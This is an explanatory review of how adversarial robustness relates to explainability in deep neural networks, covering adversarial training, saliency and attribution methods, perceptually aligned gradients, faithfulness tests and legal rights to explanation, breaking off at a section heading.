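# Robustness and explainability in deep learning, and legal demands for explainable AI

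## What do "robust", "explainable" and "faithful" mean for a deep network?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function built from many layers of simpler functions. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. These networks recognise objects in photographs, read medical scans and score applications for credit. They have two well-known defects. A change to the input too small for a person to notice can flip the output, and people cannot tell from the weights, which often number in the millions, why an input led to a decision. Researchers in adversarial robustness try to make networks resist such changes, while researchers in explainable AI try to explain how networks reach their decisions.

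Since 2018, a number of researchers have claimed that networks hardened against small changes to their inputs also give better explanations, and that work on explanations makes networks harder to fool. These claims matter outside computer science because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU AI Act and American credit law all entitle people, in some circumstances, to an explanation of an automated decision. Whether the claims are true depends on what "robust" and "explainable" mean, and researchers have used each word for several properties.

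### Classifiers, boundaries and gradients

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers such as the brightness of each pixel or the entries on a loan form, and returns a score for each class. Its decision is the class with the highest score. This rule divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with one label, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions with different labels meet.

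A tiny made-up loan model will serve for most of the definitions below. A lender converts each applicant's income and savings into points, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the model's score is the lower of the two:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$$

The lender approves the loan if the score reaches 2. Anna has 1 income point and 3 savings points, so she scores 1 and the lender turns her down.

The gradient of a score with respect to the input is a list of $d$ slopes, one per input number. Each slope measures how fast the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Anna's gradient is $(1, 0)$, so a little more income would raise her score by the same amount, and a little more savings would not change it. For a deep network, one backward pass through the layers computes all the slopes. Attackers use gradients to find the small change that flips a decision, and people who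 want an explanation draw them as a picture. This shared use is a large part of why people suspected a link between robustness and explainability.

### Prediction robustness and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the model's decision changes. Prediction robustness is the distance from an input to the nearest such change:

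$$\rho(x) = \min_{r} \|r\| \quad \text{such that the decision at } x + r \text{ differs from the decision at } x$$

The nearest point at which Anna would get her loan is $(2, 3)$, so her distance is 1. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) averages this distance over typical inputs to get a figure for the whole model. The bars around $r$ stand for a measure of size, which someone has to choose. Image researchers often use the largest change to any single pixel, or the ordinary straight-line distance. The choice is harder to justify for a loan form, because there is no obvious way to weigh a point of income against a point of savings.

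Many papers instead report worst-case accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the most damaging change of some fixed size $\varepsilon$. The two measures can give different results. A model that rejects every applicant has no decision boundary, so it is infinitely robust by distance but useless to the lender. Below, "robust model" always refers to distance, regardless of accuracy.

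Ordinary networks withstand a lot of random noise. As Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain, the decision boundary lies far from a typical input in most random directions but very close in a few, which attackers look for. Finding the exact distance to the boundary is generally intractable for a deep network. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance, but a failed one is weak evidence that the distance is large, since a better attack might have succeeded. Some methods can prove a minimum distance, but they require a lot of computation.

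The standard way to push the boundary outwards is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. For a finite set $D$ of training examples it reads:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \; \max_{r \in \mathcal{S}} \; L_{\theta}(x + r,\, y)$$

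In this formula, $L_{\theta}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network with weights $\theta$ does worse at giving the correct label $y$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, for instance all those that alter no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The inner maximisation finds the permitted change $r$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation picks the weights that minimise the resulting loss, averaged over the examples in $D$. With $r$ fixed at zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

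In practice, the inner step is approximate. Mądry and colleagues moved every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulled the image back whenever it left the permitted set, and repeated. They then trained the network on the altered images. When they ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around a single image, it kept ending at nearly the same loss, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, still classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack. The figure for handwritten digits was above 89%.

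The protection covers only the changes in $\mathcal{S}$. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that training against one type of change may not help against another, and that the procedure can require up to fifty times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Kinds of explanation

An alternative to explaining a complex model is to use an inherently interpretable one, which is simple or structured enough for a person to read directly, like the lower-of-two rule above. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models wherever they can. Her leading example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, but she reports that a list of three rules using only age and number of past crimes predicts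 equally well. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that someone must check any claim that a model is inherently interpretable. For example, researchers had made this claim about attention, a component of language networks that weights some words over others, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the network's reasoning.

Deep networks are not readable in this sense, so their users rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model is trained. Most of these are feature attributions, which score each input feature by how much it contributed to the decision. For images, the scores form a picture called a saliency map.

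The plain gradient is the oldest attribution method for deep networks and takes the least computation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) treated the network as approximately linear near the given image and shaded each pixel by the size of the score's gradient with respect to that pixel. The method's weakness is that a gradient describes only how the score changes very close to the input. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature produced the entire score.

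That example comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, who proposed integrated gradients as the remedy. The user picks a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

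The scores then sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the method accounts for the whole change in output.

LIME needs no access to the network's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hide random parts of the input (words, or patches of an image), record the network's output for each altered copy, and fit a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Its coefficients are the explanation. The linear model is meant to match the network only near the original input, and if the network is strongly nonlinear even there, there may be no small linear model that fits.

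SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, add the features one at a time, note how much the expected prediction moves as each arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

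Here $N$ is the full set of $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so software estimates the sum by sampling unless the input is small or the model is of a special kind.

These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In Anna's case, with a baseline of zero points, integrated gradients raises her income and savings together from zero. Income is the lower number all the way, so it gets all the credit, $(1, 0)$. SHAP, if missing features take their baseline value, switches the features on one at a time. The score stays at zero until both are present, so whichever arrives last gets the credit, and the average over the two orders is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Sundararajan and colleagues use this same function and input to compare their method with the game-theoretic one, and call it "somewhat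 subjective" to prefer either answer. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, go further and argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions about what a missing feature means or what to compare the input with. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

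A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change, rather than giving scores. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was denied a loan because her income was £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. Software finds a counterfactual by searching for the smallest change to the input that yields the desired decision. Often several changes would work, and the smallest may not be the most useful, since some facts about a person are easier to change than others.

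Finally, a language model can write reasons in ordinary prose, either for its own answer or for the output of another model. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a growing practice in credit scoring, in which a language model drafts the rationale from attribution scores. The text will be fluent whether or not it matches the scores. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes a further problem when a model explains its own answer. The model generates the explanation in the same way as it generated the answer, with no separate information about how the answer came about. Even so, in the experiments of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), such explanations helped other models predict what the explaining model would do, and for the best performers they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

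### Faithful, plausible, stable

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two properties that earlier papers had often merged. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. A third property, explanation stability, is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the decision stays the same.

Suppose the lender writes to Anna that her existing debts are too high. This explanation is plausible, since lenders worry about debts, but it is unfaithful, because her debts are not an input to the model. If the lender sends the same sentence to everyone it turns down, the explanation is also stable. Now suppose the lender writes instead that her savings made no difference. That is faithful, because at her current income no amount of extra savings would change the score, but Anna may find it absurd after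 saving for years.

An explanation can also be faithful and unstable. Bob has 1.0 income points and 1.1 savings points, and his gradient puts all the weight on income. If a tenth of a point moves from savings to income, his score is still 1.0 and the lender still turns him down, but the gradient now puts all the weight on savings. Both explanations are correct, because income limited his score before the change and savings limits it afterwards. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes the general pattern as a small change from $x$ to $x'$ for which $f(x) \approx f(x')$ while the explanations $g(f,x)$ and $g(f,x')$ visibly differ. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some tests of faithfulness assume this cannot happen to a faithful explanation. Bob's case suggests that this assumption is too strong and that instability sometimes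 comes from the model.

An explanation may be unfaithful even if it reproduces a model's decisions. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, the simple model can match the scores by using race even if COMPAS itself does not. Matching outputs are therefore weak evidence that an explanation relies on the same factors as the model. Researchers have other tests, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation simpler than the model to be perfectly faithful, and suggest that researchers ask how faithful it is and for which inputs.

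### Four claims under one slogan

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, a survey of the field, write that "robust models tend to be more interpretable", and add "vice versa". With the terms above, that sentence and others like it could mean any of the following:

1. Robust models have more plausible explanations. The usual evidence is that robust image models tend to have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning input gradients that show shapes a person recognises.
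2. Robust models have more faithful explanations. Recognisable shapes do not settle this, because a person's approval measures plausibility.
3. Explainable models are more robust. Here the influence runs the other way, from a model's readability, or from training that improves its explanations, to its distance from the decision boundary.
4. Stable predictions come with stable explanations. Bob's refusal is a small counterexample, though it leaves open how often real networks behave like that.

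*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* points out that a rejected applicant in most jurisdictions has a right to be told why. If the reason she gets is plausible but unfaithful, she will contest or correct the wrong thing. If robust training made explanations more faithful, regulators could get more accurate reasons by requiring robustness, but if it makes them only more plausible, the same requirement would make wrong reasons harder to spot.

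## Why do robust image classifiers produce clearer saliency maps?

The idea that robust models have more plausible explanations started with images in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Tsipras and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without adversarial training, then plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. They used handwritten digits from MNIST, small photographs from CIFAR-10, and larger photographs in broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like random noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed the edges of the object. Tsipras and colleagues had only rescaled the values and clipped the extremes, whereas earlier researchers had needed elaborate techniques to get anything recognisable from an ordinary network's gradients.

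They also used the gradients to change a photograph's pixels step by step to raise the loss, allowing a far larger total change than any used in training. With an ordinary network, the result was a noisy version of the same photograph, but with a robust one it was often a recognisable image of another class.

They reasoned that people ignore tiny pixel changes, so a network that learns to ignore them too will see more like people do. This is reasonable, but it does not explain why a gradient should resemble the image. They called their gradient experiments "only exploratory", and two years later Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues still described the readability of robust networks as unconfirmed.

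The effect could have been a quirk of adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, checked this with randomized smoothing, which makes a network robust in a different way. The smoothed network adds random noise $n$ to the input many times and averages the outputs:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 I)}\,[\,f(x+n)\,]$$

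A smoothed classifier averages its predictions over many noisy copies of an input. This average cannot change abruptly, so one can calculate a radius around each input within which the decision provably stays the same. Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, that had been trained on noisy photographs but not on adversarial examples. When they changed a photograph by following the smoothed network's gradients towards a chosen class, the picture came to resemble that class. With a lot of noise, the procedure tended to produce one coherent object, while with less noise it scattered fragments of the object over the picture.

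*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), a study of attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a trained model, supports the finding. It reports that the gradients of adversarially trained face models trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

Kaur and colleagues coined the name "perceptually aligned gradients" for what they saw in images made by following gradients, while Tsipras and colleagues had mainly looked at single saliency maps. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, note that researchers have used the name for both, and also for the clean look of gradients averaged over noisy copies of an image. A network can have clear saliency maps and still fail when used to generate images.

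### The linear case

In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) give a geometric explanation for the resemblance between image and gradient. They measure an image's straight-line distance to the decision boundary, and start with the simplest classifier, which has two classes. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $\langle x, z\rangle = \sum_i x_i z_i$, and its decision is the sign of the score.

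A change $r$ to the image moves this score by $\langle r, z \rangle$. Among all changes of a given length, the one that points along the weights $z$ moves it most, by the length of $r$ times the length of $z$. The shortest change that brings the score to zero therefore has length

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|}$$

Etmann and colleagues then define the alignment between an image and its saliency map:

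$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

The gradient of a weighted sum is the list of weights, so $\nabla f(x) = z$ and the two formulas are identical. Both equal the length of the image times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the image and the weights. For an image of fixed length, a linear classifier is therefore more robust exactly when its saliency map aligns more closely with the image.

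Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness $(2, 1)$, and a classifier has weights $(3, 4)$. The score is $6 + 4 = 10$ and the weights have length 5, so the robustness is $10/5 = 2$. A second classifier with weights $(4, -3)$, also of length 5, gives the image a score of $8 - 3 = 5$, so its robustness is $5/5 = 1$. The alignments are also 2 and 1. The first saliency map makes an angle of about 27 degrees with the image, and the second an angle of about 63 degrees.

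Someone comparing the two maps would see more of the image in the first. Both maps are exact, though, because each gradient is the true slope of its model's score at every point: $(3, 4)$ for the first model and $(4, -3)$ for the second. The more robust model's explanation is therefore easier to read but no more faithful. Robustness could not have improved faithfulness in this linear case, so any claim that robust deep networks have more faithful explanations needs to be tested separately.

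Alignment is also an imperfect measure of legibility. Etmann and colleagues warn that it depends on how the image is encoded. In the same example, suppose an engineer centres the data, a common step, by subtracting 2 from every brightness value, and adds a constant to the first classifier's score to compensate. The image is now $(0, -1)$. The classifier makes the same decisions and its robustness is still 2, but its alignment has dropped from 2 to 0.8.

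### From weighted sums to deep networks

That added constant, called a bias, weakens the link between robustness and alignment. With a bias $b$, the distance to the boundary becomes $|\langle x, z\rangle + b| / \|z\|$, which can be as large as the alignment plus $|b|/\|z\|$. If the second classifier above gets a bias of 5, its score rises to 10 and its robustness to 2, while its alignment stays at 1. It is now as robust as the first classifier was, but its saliency map is unchanged and still less legible than the first classifier's.

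Deep networks contain many biases. Most image networks also use the ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling its input doubles its score, and the same holds for any other positive factor. Any function that scales this way satisfies $f(x) = \langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle$ wherever it has a gradient, just as a weighted sum does. The lower-of-two loan score is an example. For Anna's points $(1, 3)$ and gradient $(1, 0)$, the formula gives $1 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 0 = 1$, which is her score.

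To bring the biases back, Etmann and colleagues imagine them growing in proportion to the length of the input, so that doubling the input still doubles the score. Applying the same rule to this modified network gives

$$f(x) = \langle x, \nabla_x f(x)\rangle + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial b_k}$$

The first part behaves like a linear classifier. The second is the contribution of the biases, which is constant within each of the many small regions where the network is a weighted sum plus a constant.

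A classifier with many classes changes its decision when a rival class overtakes the winner, so what counts is the gap between their scores. Let $g$ be the gradient of that gap and $\beta$ its bias part. If the network continued in a straight line all the way to the boundary, the distance would be

$$\tilde\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, g\rangle + \beta|}{\|g\|} \;\le\; \frac{|\langle x, g\rangle|}{\|g\|} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}$$

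The first term on the right is the alignment between the image and the gradient of the gap. An ordinary saliency map shows only the gradient of the winning score. Using that gradient instead adds another error term, which grows with the angle between the two gradients.

This is an upper bound on robustness, so it does not prove that robust networks have clear maps. If the error terms are small, a robust network must have a map that aligns with the image. If they are large, the bound allows a robust network to have a map that looks like static. Experiments are needed to determine which case describes real networks.

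### What happened on real images

Etmann and colleagues made their networks robust by penalizing the squared length of the loss gradient. They varied the strength of the penalty to produce models that differed in robustness. For MNIST they produced 16 models, and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 at several strengths. For each model, they created 1,000 adversarial examples with each of several attacks and recorded how far each image had to move before its classification changed. They then compared the median distance with the median alignment.

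On ImageNet, median alignment rose steadily with median robustness, whichever attack Etmann and colleagues used. On MNIST, it rose at first and then levelled off at a median linearised distance of about 2.4. The decomposition explains the levelling off, because the linear part made up nearly all of the gap between the top two scores up to that distance and then fell quickly to less than half. The stronger penalty was apparently increasing the distance through the network's biases, as in the two-pixel example. On ImageNet, the alignment term's share of the upper bound grew from below 0.55 to almost 0.85, so they conjectured that the penalty was making those networks more linear.

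The results for single images were weaker. On MNIST, the images with more robust decisions also had better-aligned maps. On ImageNet, the two had no visible relation at any strength of the penalty. Poor distance estimates are unlikely to be the reason, since the straight-line formula agreed closely with the distances found by the best attack. Etmann and colleagues suggest that a network for a problem as hard as ImageNet is too far from linear for the link to hold image by image. So a clear saliency map for one photograph is poor evidence that the network's decision on it would be hard to overturn, even if robust networks have clearer maps on average.

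### Sparse maps

These maps look clean partly because most of their pixels are close to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the type of change used in training. An attacker who may move every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ can shift a linear score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is $7\varepsilon$ for the weights $(3, 4)$. Training against this attacker therefore penalises the sum of the absolute slopes. Cutting a slope from 0.1 to 0 reduces this penalty as much as cutting one from 1.1 to 1.0, so small slopes tend to disappear. An attacker limited by straight-line distance produces a penalty based on squares, which the same two cuts reduce by 0.01 and 0.21, so small slopes can survive.

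Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for a close variant of adversarial training, applied to two-class ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. As the training set and the layer grow, and the permitted change and the penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the best achievable predictions that, among all such classifiers, minimises the average sum of absolute slopes plus a measure of complexity.

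Their experiments used deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training against changes limited per pixel made the gradients sparser, and allowing larger changes made them sparser still. Training against changes limited by straight-line distance did not make them sparser. Sparsity can therefore be only part of the explanation, because Kaur and colleagues and Etmann and colleagues used straight-line distance and still got recognisable shapes.

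### Patterns that people cannot see

The geometry so far concerns the form of the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. By a feature they mean any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number, for instance a measure of how furry it looks. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change:

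$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\phi(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{r \in \mathcal{S}}\, y\,\phi(x+r)\Big] > 0$$

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" proposes that image datasets contain many faint patterns that help predict the correct label but are easily disrupted. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a network learns these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails. An attacker can then reverse the faint patterns with a tiny change to the image.

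Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial example in which one input agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others are each very weakly correlated with it. A classifier that averages the weak inputs is more than 99% accurate, but an attacker can reverse their correlations by shifting each one slightly, which drives accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that relies on the single strong input and is 95% accurate with or without the attacker. Each classifier's saliency map would correctly show the inputs it relies on. The first classifier's map would be spread thinly over all the weak inputs and look like static, while the robust classifier's map would have one bright spot.

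To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built two training sets. In the first, they tried to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the activations in the network's last hidden layer matched those for the original. A new network that received only ordinary training on these pictures resisted adversarial changes fairly well. They built the second set the same way from an ordinary network, and a new network trained on it was accurate but had almost no robustness.

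For the second set, they altered each photograph slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then labelled it with the network's wrong answer. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these altered photographs and labels, then tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
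|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is stronger evidence than the result with random labels, where the alteration may have added a little visible information about the new class. A follow-up analysis that Ilyas and colleagues cite did find a small leak of this kind. In the bottom row, every dog might be labelled "cat", so the visible features consistently indicate the wrong answer and learning them would lower the score. The network must therefore have reached 43.7% through patterns that people do not notice.

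An ordinary network's noisy saliency map may accurately reflect the model's use of patterns that no person can recognise. If so, methods that tidy up such maps hide how the model works. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on these patterns, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Robust training would solve this problem by changing the model. For gradients, however, they offer no experiment, only a proof in a simplified setting. They prove that with two bell-shaped clouds of data, robust training can align the gradient more closely with the line joining the clouds' centres.

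*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges this view by re-examining the features under other kinds of training, such as self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. But even if the faint patterns are useful only to ordinary classifiers, they could still explain the noise in those classifiers' maps.

### Directions in which real images vary

Srinivas and colleagues offer a third explanation. Almost every possible grid of pixels looks like static, and real photographs occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all grids. A small change to a photograph can move it along this surface, producing another believable photograph, or off the surface, adding noise that no photograph contains. The researchers propose that robust networks respond much less to changes off the surface than to changes along it.

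For small changes, this is equivalent to a statement about gradients. A small random change $u$ moves the score by about $\langle \nabla f(x), u\rangle$. Splitting both the change and the gradient into a part along the surface and a part off it gives, as the noise shrinks towards zero,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

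Suppose real two-pixel images differed only in their first pixel. If a classifier had gradient $(3, 4)$, the second pixel would account for $16/25$, or 64%, of its squared gradient and of its squared response to noise, even though that pixel never varies in real images. Robust training would push the 4 towards zero, and the saliency map would show only variation found in real images.

The equivalence follows from algebra. The substantial claim is that robust training has this effect even though its penalties apply equally in all directions. Srinivas and colleagues argue that slopes along the surface help the network tell real images apart, so removing them reduces accuracy, whereas removing slopes off the surface does not. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this. They add that an ideal classifier would also ignore variation along the surface that is irrelevant to the label,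 such as the background behind a bird.

To test the idea, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods, at strengths from weak to extreme. A separate network estimated the surface at each image so they could add noise along it or off it. The ordinary networks were more sensitive to noise off the surface. As robustness training became stronger, this sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the surface stayed about the same. At extreme strengths, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and so did accuracy.

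They also measured how natural each classifier's gradient looks. They compared it with the output of a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise, because that output shows how to change an image to make it more typical. For the comparison they used a similarity score that matches human judgements well. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. In a further experiment, they placed a meaningless letter "A" beside the digits of MNIST. The robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was far greater than for an ordinary network.

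The peak is hard to reconcile with the linear account, in which alignment always increases with robustness. The comparison is inexact because Etmann and colleagues measured resemblance to the image itself, while Srinivas and colleagues measured resemblance to a diffusion model's output. Still, if the peak is real, a developer who kept increasing robustness would eventually lose both accuracy and clear maps.

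### How much robustness is needed?

Networks produce clear saliency maps well before they become strongly robust. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 to resist image changes of different sizes. The smallest possible step in a pixel's brightness is 1/255. The table shows the share of images that each network classified correctly without an attack and under two attacks.

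| Largest change in training | No attack | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The network trained against changes of 1/255 lost no accuracy on unaltered images, and its gradients already followed the object in the photograph, even though the network failed under the stronger attack. Aggarwal and colleagues judged the gradients by eye, but Lunk and colleagues later measured something similar: training against small changes made gradients sparser at nearly the same accuracy. This is probably because training against tiny changes can make the network's output more regular immediately around an image, the only region a gradient reflects, without moving the decision boundary very far.

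Aggarwal and colleagues also used heat maps from their networks to find birds in photographs. The maps located the bird correctly in 60% of cases for an ordinary network, 78% for the network trained against the smallest changes, and 70% for the one trained against the largest. This fits with a peak at moderate robustness. However, locating the bird shows only that a map is sensible, not that it reflects what the network used, which could be the branch the bird sits on.

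Generating pictures from scratch takes far more robustness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) started from random noise and followed the gradients of 18 CIFAR-10 networks until each was at least 90% confident of a class. Most of the results still looked like noise to a person, including those for every class from a network that classified 43% of images correctly under attack. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable pictures, and only for a few classes, such as horse, dog and deer.

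Tsipras and colleagues started from photographs, and Kaur and colleagues started from photographs or from noise shaped to resemble the average image of a class. Moderately robust networks therefore seem to have clear gradients only near real images; further away, the same networks will confidently label static as a horse.

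## Are the explanations of robust models more faithful, or only easier to read?

In the linear case, the more robust classifier had the more legible saliency map, but both maps were exact. Deep networks may behave differently. Looking at their maps cannot show whether they do, because a map can show a bird clearly and still contain almost no information about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this with two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

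In the first test, they replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output, and redrew the saliency map after each step. Random weights erase what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same when the diagnoses are random, it cannot have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

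Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through the network, produces much cleaner pictures, but they stayed the same even when all the weights were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that finds outlines in any picture without using a network. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird survived several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the scores soon bore no relation to the original ones. The outline survived because the method multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's own value (when the baseline is black), so the photograph remains visible whatever the slopes are.

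*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed too when the images were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. The tests are therefore less decisive about particular methods than they first seemed. Passing them also doesn't show that a map is correct, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. But the warning against judging maps by eye still holds, and most of the early evidence about robust networks consisted of maps judged that way.

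### Removing what the explanation ranks highest

The usual way to measure faithfulness is to remove features and watch the prediction. A researcher ranks the features by their attribution scores, removes the top one, runs the model again, removes the next, and so on. If the explanation has found what the model used, the model's confidence in its original decision should fall quickly. A common score is the average fall over the first $L$ removals, where $x^{(k)}$ is the input without its $k$ highest-ranked features:

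$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

One difficulty is that removing a feature is a large change, while some explanations describe the effects of small changes. Anna, with 1 income point and 3 savings points, had the gradient $(1, 0)$, so only income affects her score when the change is small. But setting either her income or her savings to zero takes her score from 1 to 0, so the rankings "income first" and "savings first" do equally well on the test.

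A more serious problem is that removing parts of an input creates one unlike any the model has seen. Blacked-out patches in a photograph may confuse a network whether or not they cover anything important. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives an example from film reviews. A network was 99% confident that the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" was positive. Hiding the three words that integrated gradients ranked highest, "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", lowered its confidence to 72%. Hiding more words then raised it to 95% when only "words" was left, although "words" alone is no more positive than "The", "and" and "words" together. The network was reacting to strings of blanks that had not appeared in its training. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, accordingly finds "severe limitations" in removal scores as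 measures of faithfulness.

The problem gets worse when researchers compare two models, which they must do to show that robust models have more faithful explanations. Crothers and colleagues hid words in order of importance until the decision changed, and gave a higher score the fewer words this took. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models, on classifying Wikipedia comments as toxic or harmless. The two were almost equally accurate, but BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8. RoBERTa's decision never changed for 86% of the comments, however many words the researchers hid, compared with 9% for BERT.

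RoBERTa's low score is hardly a fault. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and hiding words in a harmless comment will rarely make it toxic, so the model's decision ought to stay the same. Crothers and colleagues point out that hiding the most important words closely resembles an adversarial attack, so a model scores lower for resisting attack. They conclude that removal scores can be used to compare explanations of one model but should not be used to rank different models.

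### A dataset with a known answer

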